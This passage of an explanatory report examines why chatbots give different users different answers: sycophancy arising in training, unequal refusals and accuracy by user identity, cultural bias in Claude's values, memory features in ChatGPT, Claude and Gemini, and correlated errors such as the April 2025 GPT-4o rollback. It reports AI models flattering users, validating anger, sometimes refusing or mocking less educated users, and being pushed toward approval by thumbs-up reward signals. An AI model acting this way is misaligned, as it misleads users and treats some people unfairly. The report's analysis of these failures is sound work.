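new odds = old odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

where the odds are those of an agreeable answer against a correct one, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose that raters prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5, and that β is 0.1. Then training multiplies the model's odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that gave the agreeable answer 10% of the time before would give it about 87% of the time afterwards. Real training stops short of this ideal, but the example shows how a model can end up far more agreeable than the people who rated it.

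Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked whether this is what happens. They took three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, with 3 to 8 billion weights) whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They gave every copy three tests: whether it drops a correct answer when the user objects, whether it sides with the user's opinions, and whether it flatters the user when giving personal advice. Averaging their scores over the three models gives this picture, where higher means more sycophantic:

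| Test | Text prediction only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters the user in advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase in flattery came during supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose most, from 82% to 94%, in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify.

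These results are strong evidence that preference training is not the only cause, at least in small models. They are weaker evidence against human approval as the original cause, because people choose or write many of the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, and others come from older chatbots that were trained on approval. Large commercial models may also go through much heavier preference training, and OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 showed that a late change can have a large effect.

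Earlier studies also disagreed. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a 2022 study found that large models already agreed with users before any preference training, but a 2023 rerun on OpenAI's models found little or no such agreement until later training. The paper attributes part of the conflict to measurement. A model changes its answer only when the user's suggestion has enough weight to overcome the model's commitment to its original answer. If training makes a model firmer about facts, it will change fewer answers even if it gives the user's opinion the same weight. That could explain why the values in the first row of the table fall while those in the second rise.

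*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) traced the same influence inside models. A model computes each word in a series of steps called layers. The user's opinion affected the calculation several layers before the model retrieved an answer, and then biased the retrieval. So a model that agrees with a user's wrong opinion may not have reached the right answer first. Opinions stored in the product's memory also enter the context, so they can have a similar effect.

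### Accuracy and refusals for different groups

The best-known evidence of unequal accuracy comes from Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, placing a short biography of an invented user before each one. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Of its refusals to less educated users, 44% were condescending or mocking. Claude had correctly answered some of the same questions for other users, so it didn't lack the knowledge to answer them.

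This was unjustified, since a user's schooling doesn't change the answer to a science question. But language models wrote most of the biographies, often as caricatures, and all three models tested are now old.

Recent results on refusals are less alarming. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) gave GPT-4 and a second model 30 requests for career advice on behalf of each of eight identity groups, and neither model refused any. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) asked models to score a patient's pain from a transcript with no useful information about it, then changed the patient from White to Black. Four models gave enough scores to compare, and none showed a significant difference. But with only 18 to 46 pairs per model, the study could easily have missed a small bias.

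Occupation has also been a weak cue. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) tested six models on 654 posts by people with suicidal thoughts. Under one set of instructions, the model that refused most often did so 17.7% of the time when the writer was a student, 17.6% when the writer was a teacher and 15.9% when the post gave no identity. Under the other set, it refused students and teachers less often than people who gave no identity.

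Larger gaps appear on sensitive subjects, mainly in small models. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete sentences about race, religion, gender and politics, and collected more than 24,000 responses. One model, Gemma 3 12B, was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was White. The gap almost disappeared when the request came in African American Vernacular English instead. The other model, Qwen 3 VL 8B, never refused.

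Haq and Saldías attribute the gap to safety training that reacts to explicit identity words. Their own count makes this doubtful, because only 38 of the 1,743 responses they classed as refusals were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The stated-identity prompts also worded their instructions differently from the dialect prompts, which may have made the task harder to recognise. Neither objection explains why Black users got more evasions than White users, because those two prompts differed by a single word. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) provides clearer evidence of a reaction to identity words. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to the harmless sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity."

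A user can also get a worse answer without any refusal. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, used a language model to translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English of varying fluency. They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models. Each one-point rise in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the answer's score by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Going from the lowest to the highest rating in one aspect would therefore add 0.12 to 0.42 points.

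Weak organisation and limited vocabulary in a request carried over into the models' answers, though spelling and grammar mistakes mostly didn't. This matters because many people use a chatbot to make up for limited English. The size of the effect is less certain, since another language model scored the answers and its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.55). This gap adds to the one between languages. Swahili speakers who switch to English to get more accurate answers may lose some quality because their English is less fluent.

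### Stereotyped assumptions

Models can also make assumptions about the user that the question gives no reason for. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026), every model evaluated showed significant gender stereotyping in at least two of three areas: careers, science and power. The researchers had picked models that were good at inferring gender, so the result doesn't measure how common the problem is among models in general.

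For a more concrete measure, Tonneau and colleagues compared the salaries that each model recommended for the same job and qualifications when it inferred that the user was Black and when it inferred that the user was White. The recommendations differed by $427 for Llama 3.1, $339 for OLMo 2 and $1,239 for GPT-5.2. Race should not affect the recommendation, so a gap in either direction is unjustified.

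Stereotyping can also affect how much a model tells someone. Haq and Saldías asked about Jesse Jackson Jr., a former US congressman who went to prison for corruption. Users who said they were Black or Singaporean mostly got vague phrases such as "legal trouble", while answers to requests in dialect mentioned the conviction and the prison term. This is only one example, and across all the prompts, answers were on average just 0.023 points more negative, on a scale from 0 to 1, when users didn't state their identity.

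### Claude's values across cultures

Sycophancy researchers criticise models for changing their answers too readily. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) makes almost the opposite complaint about Claude. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written set of principles called a constitution. Pourdavood argues that these principles come from one cultural tradition and that Claude applies them to everyone.

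He took 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, choosing those on which countries disagree most. He put each question to Claude Sonnet 4 five times and compared the answers with national averages from 90 countries. He also rewrote each question as a request for advice. A question about whether homosexuality is justifiable, for instance, became a message from a father whose son had just come out. He sent each request once with no location and once for each of 12 countries, adding a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". Another instance of Claude scored the values implied by the advice, and a human who checked 40 of the scores mostly agreed with them.

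Claude's answers correlated most closely with the averages for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand, and least with Libya's (0.28). The United States came 14th. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers (66%), Claude's position lay outside the range of the 90 national averages. Pourdavood describes these as positions that no human population holds.

That description is easy to misread, because the study compares a single respondent with averages. One question was whether people would object to having drug addicts as neighbours, coded 1 for yes and 2 for no. Claude answered 2. The highest national average was 1.64, so Claude scored above every country, but 64% of people in that highest-scoring country gave the same answer as Claude. On a question with two options, any individual's answer falls outside the range of national averages unless everyone in some country gave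 that answer. All eight of the study's tolerance questions are about unwanted neighbours and take this yes-or-no form.

The problem is milder on longer scales but doesn't go away. Claude gave homosexuality 10 out of 10. The most accepting country averaged 9.02, so many people there presumably also chose 10. A fairer test would count how many individual respondents fall outside the range of national averages as often as Claude does. If very few do, Claude's combination of views is unusual. The correlations are better evidence because they compare the pattern of answers across many questions. They support the claim that Claude's values are closest to those of northern Europe and the English-speaking countries.

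Naming a country hardly changed the values in Claude's advice. The average shift was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and naming any of the 12 countries made no significant overall difference. The score moved in only a quarter of the comparisons, and in 60% of those it moved towards the named country's values. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since Claude answered each request only once per country.

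The detailed results give little support to the claim in the paper's abstract that Claude adjusted its tone to the user's country. The mix of direct advice, balanced advice and deference to the user's own culture was much the same for every country, and Claude deferred in only 3.5% of answers overall. Tone varied far more by subject. Claude gave direct advice on 80% of the questions about gender and family but on only 13% of those about moral issues such as abortion and euthanasia.

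The study also cannot show that the constitution is responsible. Removing the system prompt made Claude refuse more often but left its values almost unchanged, which suggests that the values are in the weights. They could have got there through the constitution, the training text or human ratings. Separating these would require testing a version of Claude trained without the constitution, or at least running the same test on other companies' models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave very similar answers to Sonnet's, but Anthropic trained both, so the similarity doesn't help separate them.

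Pourdavood notes that a universalist would welcome the same guidance for everyone, while a pluralist would want it to reflect the user's society. Separating facts from values resolves part of this disagreement. Fathers in Egypt and Sweden face different laws and risks to their sons, so good advice to them should differ even if it rests on the same principle. The study scored only the values each answer implied, so a warning about Egyptian law could have made the advice much more useful without changing the score.

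## What a chatbot remembers between sessions, and how memory changes its answers

In Pourdavood's test of Claude, the requests from Egypt all included the word "Egypt". With memory, a user doesn't need to repeat such a detail. Once he has mentioned his country, his job or an illness, the software can add it to the context of a question he asks about something else months later, when he may have forgotten mentioning it.

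### How a detail gets from one chat into another

Suppose that in March Karim asks a chatbot for help planning meals and mentions that he takes warfarin. In June he opens a new chat and asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a bad back. His earlier mention of warfarin can affect the answer only if the software saves it, keeps it, retrieves it and puts it in the context.

The model can write the note during the March conversation, for instance when Karim types "remember that I take warfarin". Or a separate process can later extract what seems useful from his old chats. Both methods produce ordinary text, such as "Takes warfarin", which the company stores with Karim's account.

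The simplest way to use such notes is to paste all of them into every new chat. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the usual design because people who got chatbots to reveal their system prompts found a fixed block of notes about the user there. ChatGPT is now more selective. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it looks for relevant details only when they are likely to improve a response. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that these details may then go into the new chat much as custom instructions do, which are directions a user writes once for all chats.

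So the m in the earlier notation is usually only part of what the company has stored. If M is the whole store for one user, x the question and h the conversation, then

m = select(M, x)

M(new) = update(M(old), h)

The first line happens before an answer and the second during or after a conversation.

Any of these steps can go wrong. The software might never save the note, or might save the wrong drug. It might not connect a question about a bad back with a note about blood. Or the note might be in the context but have no effect on the model's answer. Karim could get the same bad advice in all four cases, so he couldn't tell from the answer which one had happened.

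Memory can also change which web pages the model retrieves. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use remembered details in its search queries, such as a user's diet or location when searching for restaurants. Two people who type the same question can therefore get different answers because the model retrieves different pages, as well as because it remembers different details about them.

The first version of the feature might not have saved Karim's note. OpenAI said in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user explicitly asked. The company now warns on its help page that memory can include sensitive information the user shares. The older caution could make advice less safe for someone on warfarin, because safe advice depended on the information he might least want a company to store.

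### From saved notes to "dreaming"

OpenAI tested memory on a small share of users in February 2024 and launched it that April, and by September free users had it too. This version kept a list of saved memories, which the model wrote only during a conversation and usually only after a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares this to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. The saved memories also went out of date, so in August the list could still show the July trip as upcoming.

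In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past chats as well as the list of saved memories. A background process, which the company calls dreaming, picked out details from the chat history that might help in future conversations. Users no longer had to ask ChatGPT to remember things. Plus and Pro subscribers got this first, and in June 2025 free users got a lighter version that covered only recent conversations. ChatGPT could therefore draw on more of a subscriber's past chats than a free user's, in addition to any difference in the model they used.

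The version that OpenAI released in June 2026 uses dreaming as its main memory system. Dreaming combines information from many chats and revises it over time, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Users can read a summary of the result, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes as a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. OpenAI started with Plus and Pro users in the United States. It said it had cut the computing needed to serve free users about fivefold, which made it practical to offer them dreaming for the first time.

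OpenAI compared the three generations on three tests. The first checks whether ChatGPT recalls a fact about the user when a question depends on it. The second checks whether it follows a stated preference, for example by suggesting meals without meat to a vegetarian. The third uses questions whose right answers have changed over time. The scores below are all OpenAI's. The 2025 preference score comes from Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, and the rest come from The Decoder.

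| OpenAI's test | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and early dreaming | 2026: new dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls a relevant fact | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Follows a preference | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Takes account of time passing | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The improvement is large, though OpenAI wrote and marked the tests itself and didn't publish the number of questions. The 2026 system still failed to follow a preference 29% of the time. That failure rate is tolerable for someone who dislikes crowded restaurants, but if it also applied to medicines, Karim would be unwise to rely on the note.

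A model also scores higher on all three tests by using what is in memory. As OpenAI describes them, none of the tests measures whether the model leaves out memories that are irrelevant to the question. A system could improve on every row of the table while bringing a user's hobbies and opinions into more answers where they don't belong.

OpenAI's own examples illustrate how much memory can change an answer. The company gave ChatGPT the same request for help with a trip to Singapore, with and without memory. Without memory, the plan included street-food halls, Chinatown and Little India, with the beach resort of Sentosa as an option for the last day. With memory of a user who likes photographing wildlife and dislikes cramped seating, ChatGPT set aside a full day for the bird park and the night zoo, recommended proper restaurants over food halls on the first night, and advised skipping Sentosa.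 Both plans are sensible, but two colleagues on the same business trip who compared them might conclude that the chatbot had contradicted itself about whether to visit Sentosa.

### Checking, correcting and deleting

ChatGPT users can look in two places to find out why they got a particular answer. The memory summary gives an overview of what ChatGPT may use, and a list called Sources can appear under an answer to show which chat, saved memory, file or email contributed to it. OpenAI released Sources along with GPT-5.5 Instant, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. OpenAI says that the summary may omit details and that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response.

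Sources also disappear when a user shares a conversation by link. If Karim sends Anna his ibuprofen answer, she sees a firm warning with no sign that it depended on his prescription. She may wonder why the chatbot told her she could take it, or stop taking a drug that is safe for her.

In principle, Karim can easily correct a memory by typing a correction into the summary, editing a saved memory or telling the chatbot that something has changed. Deleting is harder, because the same fact can be in several places. If he stops taking warfarin and wants to remove every mention of it, he has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where he first mentioned it, since deleting one doesn't necessarily delete the other. He also has to check the summary, his other chats (including archived ones), any prescription he uploaded, and any connected app, such as a Gmail account with messages from the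 pharmacy.

Two of the controls do less than their names suggest. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up but leaves the original chat or file in place. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats either, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns it back on. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. It may also take up to 30 days to remove what it has derived from past chats after a user turns off the feature that draws on them.

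For a single question, a temporary chat avoids most of this. In 2024, temporary chats never used memory. Now the user must select "Unpersonalized" before the chat begins to keep out memories, custom instructions and plugins. Even then, OpenAI may use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. A temporary chat doesn't create memories unless the user saves it, which turns it into an ordinary chat.

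### How Claude and Gemini handle memory

Anthropic and Google have developed similar memory features in different ways. Claude used to summarise a conversation after it ended. Since August 2026 it has added topics to memory during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the new date is available in the next conversation. Claude's memory also covers Cowork, Anthropic's tool for handing over longer tasks, but only for tasks that run on Anthropic's servers rather than the user's computer.

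Gemini can draw on more personal data because Google already holds so much of it. Its Personal Intelligence feature can use past chats, the user's instructions and data from connected Google services. Google lists photos, YouTube history, and saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping. Before each answer, the software checks whether any of this would help. Google turned on the use of past chats by default when it introduced the feature, according to its *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*.

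| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources besides chats | Uploaded files; connected apps such as Gmail | Cowork tasks run in the cloud | Photos, Search, Maps, Shopping, YouTube |
| When free users got it | Saved memories in 2024; recent chats in June 2025 | March 2026 | Past chats from February 2026, except in Europe |
| Memory off for one chat | Choose an unpersonalised temporary chat before starting | Switch memory off before starting | Switch it off at any point, though earlier parts of the chat still count |

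The date for Claude comes from Syracuse University's announcement of the change to students and staff, and the date for Gemini comes from 9to5Google (2026). Because of the gap for Europe, free Gemini users in Paris and Toronto could, at least for a time, get different answers to the same question, since the model could use past chats only for the user in Toronto.

These designs also limit where a memory can be used within one account. Claude gives every project (a folder of related chats and files) its own memory, separate from other projects and from ordinary chats. ChatGPT offers a similar setting, project-only memory, which prevents chats in a project from drawing on chats outside it, and vice versa. A lawyer with two clients could use a project for each to keep their affairs separate. The same model would then give her different answers in each project.

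### Keeping one user's memory from another's

Ordinary software keeps Karim's notes out of Anna's answers by looking up the notes that belong to the signed-in account and adding only those to the model's context. The model's weights play no part in this. The same model serves both users, and it would process Karim's notes in Anna's context just as it processes her own. The separation is therefore as reliable as the databases and connections around the model.

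The safeguards that keep users' data separate have failed before. In March 2023, before ChatGPT had memory, some users saw the titles of other people's chats in their own history. OpenAI attributed this to a bug in an open-source library that carried requests and replies over shared connections. If the server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay in the connection, and an unrelated request would receive it. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline to fix the bug. It later said the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

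A user can easily spot someone else's chat title in their sidebar, but a similar bug in a memory system could be much harder to notice, because the other person's text would go into the context and the user would see only its effect on the answer. If another user's note about blood thinners ended up in Anna's context, she might get a warning about them and take it for ordinary caution.

Information about other people can also enter a user's memory without a bug. When two members of a household share one account, the software cannot easily identify whose preferences it is storing. When a user connects his email, the chatbot's memory can draw on messages that other people wrote. If Karim has connected his email to ChatGPT and Anna emails him about her back trouble, ChatGPT could use her message in one of his chats without her consent.

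Training is the other way one user's information can reach other users. People with personal accounts can opt out, which keeps both their chats and remembered information out of training. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business and education products.

### When a stored belief colours a neutral question

PersistBench tests what OpenAI's three scores leave out, namely whether a model ignores memories that it should ignore. (*OP-Bench*, another benchmark from early 2026, tests for excessive personalisation.) Each item in PersistBench consists of a set of notes about an invented user and one question. There are 500 items of three kinds:

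- 200 test for leakage between domains, where a note about one part of the user's life affects an answer about another. An invented example would be a note about failing exams at school that turns up in advice on a knee injury.
- 200 test for sycophancy caused by memory. The question is neutral and has an objective answer, but the notes record a belief or an identity that the model might play up to.
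- 100 are controls in which the notes really are needed. Without them, a model that ignored all memory would get a perfect score.

The researchers put the notes into a realistic system prompt, followed by the question, and had another language model grade each answer from 1 to 5 for inappropriate influence. They counted a score of 3 or more as a failure. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97% for sycophancy.

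The researchers searched for items that cause failures, so the 97% figure doesn't show how often memory spoils answers in general. One language model generated combinations of notes and questions, another scored how badly three test models handled them, and a search program kept developing the worst cases. The researchers then checked the top items on three more models not used in the search, added harmless notes to make each profile more realistic (about ten notes on average), and had people review every item. If memory distorted the answer to just one neutral question in a hundred, a search that kept only those questions would still produce a benchmark with a failure rate near 100%.

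The results show that the weakness is widespread, because test items found with a few models also made most of the others fail. Measuring how often it affects ordinary chats would take a random sample of real questions, each asked with and without the user's memory. The models tested are also no longer current. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2, which had the lowest failure rates for both leakage and sycophancy. ChatGPT's current system selects which memories to include, whereas the benchmark's basic setup gives the model all of them.

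People can also disagree about what counts as a failure. The largest group of sycophancy items, 81 of the 200, concerns the user's professional beliefs or attributes. A nurse and a parent should sometimes get different answers, so a grader has to decide whether the note changed each answer's substance or only its presentation. Pulipaka and colleagues use a language model as the grader. The clearest failures are probably the cases where the answer supports the user's sense of who they are, and these produced the most sycophantic responses.

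The control items showed that the ability to use needed memories was only weakly related to the ability to ignore unneeded ones across all the models. Claude Opus 4.5 did best at using needed memories, and GPT-5.2 did best at ignoring unneeded ones. If forgetting were the only way to avoid misusing memories, the models best at ignoring unneeded memories would have been clearly the worst at using needed ones. The weak relationship suggests that a developer could improve one ability without giving up much of the other.

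How serious a wrong answer is also depends on whether the user's mistaken belief comes from the question or from memory. In the study by Seo and colleagues, the user stated the belief in the question, so he could see it and remove it. A belief stored in memory may come from a chat months earlier, and even a neutrally worded question can then get an answer that leans towards what the user used to think.

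### Five days of advice from a chatbot with memory

PersistBench uses invented people. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial at Google DeepMind, is the most thorough study of how memory affects real people. The researchers recruited people online to talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had a set topic, such as personal boundaries or a difficult conversation they needed to have. In total, 992 people finished and provided usable data.

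Participants first filled in a long questionnaire about their lives, personality, values and politics. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups. In the control group, the chatbot had no information from the questionnaire or from earlier days. In the memory group, the chatbot's context included a summary of the earlier conversations, which a model rewrote each night. In the survey group, the chatbot's context included a profile drawn from the questionnaire.

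The chatbots in the memory and survey groups also had instructions on how to personalise. They were told to use only relevant details and work them in subtly, but also that "very few of your responses should be generic". They were told not to reveal directly that they had the notes, but participants still rated both chatbots as substantially more personalised than the control.

| What the researchers measured | Change over the study, all groups | Memory group compared with control | Survey group compared with control |
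|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | Rose | No difference | No difference |
| Its competence and usefulness | Rose | No difference | No difference |
| How intimate the chats felt | Rose | No difference | No difference |
| Personal details counted in the chats | Rose | Rose faster | No clear difference |
| Willingness to follow its advice | Rose | Lower from the first day | Lower at first, then catching up |
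| Accepting impossible suggestions | Measured once | No difference | No difference |
| Accepting plausible suggestions | Measured once | Slightly higher | No difference |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | – | No difference | No difference |
| Comfort asking a human expert | Fell, except in the survey group | No difference | Higher |
| Approval of asking chatbots for advice | Rose | Lower at the end | Lower at the end |
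| Approval of seeking care from chatbots | Rose | Lower at the end | No difference |
| Approval of chatbot friendship, and of sharing intimate details | Rose | No difference | No difference |
| Regret, creepiness, appropriateness, liking, confidence in oneself | – | No difference | No difference |

The most common entry in the last two columns is "no difference". People came to feel closer to the chatbot and find it more useful, but just as much when it started from nothing each day. The researchers conclude that repeated use mattered more than personalisation. The comparison between groups supports this, but it is less certain that the chatbot caused the changes the groups shared, because every group used one. Thinking about relationships for five days, or answering the same questions every evening, might also have changed some of the ratings.

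The suggestion test was a separate task on the last day, in which participants chose uses for a household item. Some of the chatbot's suggestions were impossible. The memory group accepted no more of the impossible ones than the control group did, and slightly more of the plausible ones, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations.

The finding most relevant to memory is that the number of personal details in each participant's messages rose faster in the memory group, by about 0.25 per session compared with about 0.16 in the control group. Yet the memory group did not rate its conversations as any more intimate, so people may have been telling the chatbot more without realising it. The evidence is modest, because the difference in average counts over the whole study (3.34 compared with 3.04) narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction.

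After the very first session, participants in the memory group were already less willing to follow the chatbot's advice than the control group. Memory can't have caused this gap, because there were no earlier conversations to remember. Akbulut and colleagues note in a footnote that the chatbot already had its instructions to personalise, which may explain the gap. In their discussion, they also suggest that people found it intrusive for a chatbot to "know" them so soon. That could apply to the survey group, but the memory group showed a gap of about the same size without any stored information, so the instructions are the simpler explanation for both groups.

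The researchers corrected for multiple testing only on the outcomes they had registered in advance. Most of the differences in the table come from exploratory tests without that correction, and several are close to the 5% threshold. With a few dozen tests, one or two such results would likely appear by chance. The firmest difference between the groups is the survey group's greater comfort with asking human experts, which remained significant after the correction but doesn't concern memory of past chats.

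Five days may also be too short. The participants discussed assigned subjects with a chatbot that had at most four earlier conversations to draw on, while some ChatGPT users have several years' worth. An earlier trial that Akbulut and colleagues cite likewise found that access to past chats did not make a chatbot more appealing or improve users' wellbeing, though it did make people more likely to regard the chatbot as a friend than as a tool.

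### Steadier for one person, further apart between people

If a chatbot without memory is evenly split on a question, such as whether to rent or buy a home, it answers "rent" with a probability of 0.5 for every user. If Anna asks in two separate chats, her answers agree half the time, and her answer matches Karim's equally often.

Now suppose both have used the chatbot for a year. Anna's notes include her frequent moves for work, and the probability of "rent" rises to 0.9 for her. Karim's notes include his three children and steady job, and the probability falls to 0.1 for him.

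| Two answers compared | Agree without memory | Agree with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's, in two chats | 50% | 82% |
| Karim's, in two chats | 50% | 82% |
| Anna's and Karim's | 50% | 18% |

Each of them gets steadier advice, and they now usually get opposite advice. On this question that is an improvement, because the advice used to vary randomly for both of them and now mostly reflects their different circumstances.

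Memory makes a person's answers more consistent only when it pushes them strongly toward one answer, and that answer can be wrong. Suppose the model gets a fact right 90% of the time, and Karim's notes contain a mistaken belief about it. If the notes lower its accuracy to 50%, then by the same arithmetic, two of his answers will agree 50% of the time instead of 82%. If they lower accuracy to 10%, agreement returns to 82%, but the answer he usually gets is wrong.

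Users who doubt a chatbot's answer often open a new chat and ask again. Without memory, the model generates a new answer from the same starting point, so a mistake caused by chance may well disappear. With memory, each new chat includes the same saved notes, so a mistake caused by a note recurs every time. To get a useful second opinion, users have to switch memory off first.

Memory can also preserve the results of chance. The nightly summary in the DeepMind experiment covered what both the chatbot and the participant had said, so the chatbot's earlier advice became part of the context for its later advice. If a model that is evenly split happens to tell Anna to rent, and a summary records that she plans to go on renting, later answers will probably build on that plan. If the model had happened to give the other answer on the first day, she could have made the opposite plan. This persistence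 can help the user when the first answer was good. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), one memory system's rate of sycophancy on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant had pushed back earlier, and correct memories could also help.

How consistent the answers stay over months depends on how the memory is designed. A saved memory stays the same until the user deletes it. The software revises what dreaming produces, so Anna could get different advice in June and in September even if her question, settings and views were the same. The change is often right, for example when a trip has ended. But she would have to read the summary regularly to know about the change, and the summary doesn't include everything.

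## How one error or one update reaches every user

Memory can make Anna's and Karim's answers differ, but both answers still depend on the same model weights, standard system prompt and software that assembles the context. A fault in any of these can reach everyone whose question it affects. A mistake that many people receive because they rely on the same source is called a correlated error.

### The same average with a wider spread

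Suppose a million people ask a question that an adviser gets wrong with probability 2%. If each person has a separate adviser and the advisers err independently, about 20,000 people get the wrong answer, and the number will almost certainly be within a few hundred of that. If everyone shares one adviser who gives them all the same answer, the expected number is still 20,000, but there is a 98% chance that nobody gets the wrong answer and a 2% chance that all million do.

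The standard deviation measures how far a number typically strays from its average. In this example it is about 140 with independent advisers and about 140,000 with one shared answer. The general formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) ρ]

where N is the number of people, p is the probability of a wrong answer, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two people's errors. When errors are independent, ρ is 0. When everyone is right or wrong together, it is 1. Each person contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of people adds ρp(1 − p). A million people form almost a trillion such pairs, so even a weak correlation soon outweighs everything else. With ρ at just 0.01, the standard deviation is already about 14,000.

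A chatbot's ρ is usually below 1 because the software draws words separately for each user. If q is the chance that the model gets a particular question wrong, and q varies from question to question, then

ρ = (variance of q) / (p (1 − p))

where p is the average of q. A model that always gets the same 2% of questions wrong has a ρ of 1. A model that gets 4% of questions wrong half the time has the same average error rate, but its ρ is about 0.49 and the standard deviation for a million users is about 98,000. So random sampling makes the errors less correlated, but in this example it narrows the spread by less than a third.

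Over a year of different questions, each person can expect the same number of wrong answers either way. How the errors are spread matters when the harm grows faster than the number of people affected. If a wrong answer sends 20,000 people with mild fevers to hospital, a large country's emergency departments can probably cope, but they couldn't handle a million. The comparison assumes both kinds of adviser are equally accurate. If the shared one is wrong only 1% of the time, it misleads half as many people on average.

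### Second opinions from the same source

People often catch mistakes by comparing what they have heard. If 101 independent advisers are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 98% of the time. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, the chance that a group's majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows, provided that each member does better than chance and the errors are independent (summarised in Hedden and Raghavan, 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*).

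If 101 copies of a model always agree and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is also right only 60% of the time. Because the vote is unanimous, a wrong answer looks more certain than it would after a vote of 55 to 46.

However, 98% is too generous a standard for judging chatbots, because human advisers aren't independent either. They read the same newspapers and learn from the same textbooks. In terms of variance, n advisers with correlation ρ are worth about

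n / (1 + (n − 1) ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, 101 advisers are worth about nine, and their majority is right roughly 73% of the time. However many more join, they will never be worth more than ten.

Asking one chatbot the same question repeatedly helps only with errors that come from random sampling. If the model has learned something false, a user will keep getting the same wrong answer. They will also get it from a friend who, without saying so, asked the same chatbot.

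### A training update: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes to the way it responds". The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

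The update changed the model's weights and combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback and fresher data. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that determine which kinds of answers training makes more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

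OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and got good results from both its standard test questions and a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the trial users liked the new version, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was a poor independent check because it measured success partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of data that had probably helped to cause the problem.

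At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Fewer people must have used the faulty version, because it was available for less than a week and ChatGPT also offered other models.

Early use and user feedback made the problem clear. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The episode lasted about five days.

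OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour can now block a launch. Describing how an update changes a model's answers may be harder. In August 2024, the company announced an earlier GPT-4o update that users tended to prefer, but admitted that it couldn't say exactly how the answers differed. A developer that can't describe a change is also unlikely to know which tests to run.

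### Changed instructions: Grok in May and July 2025

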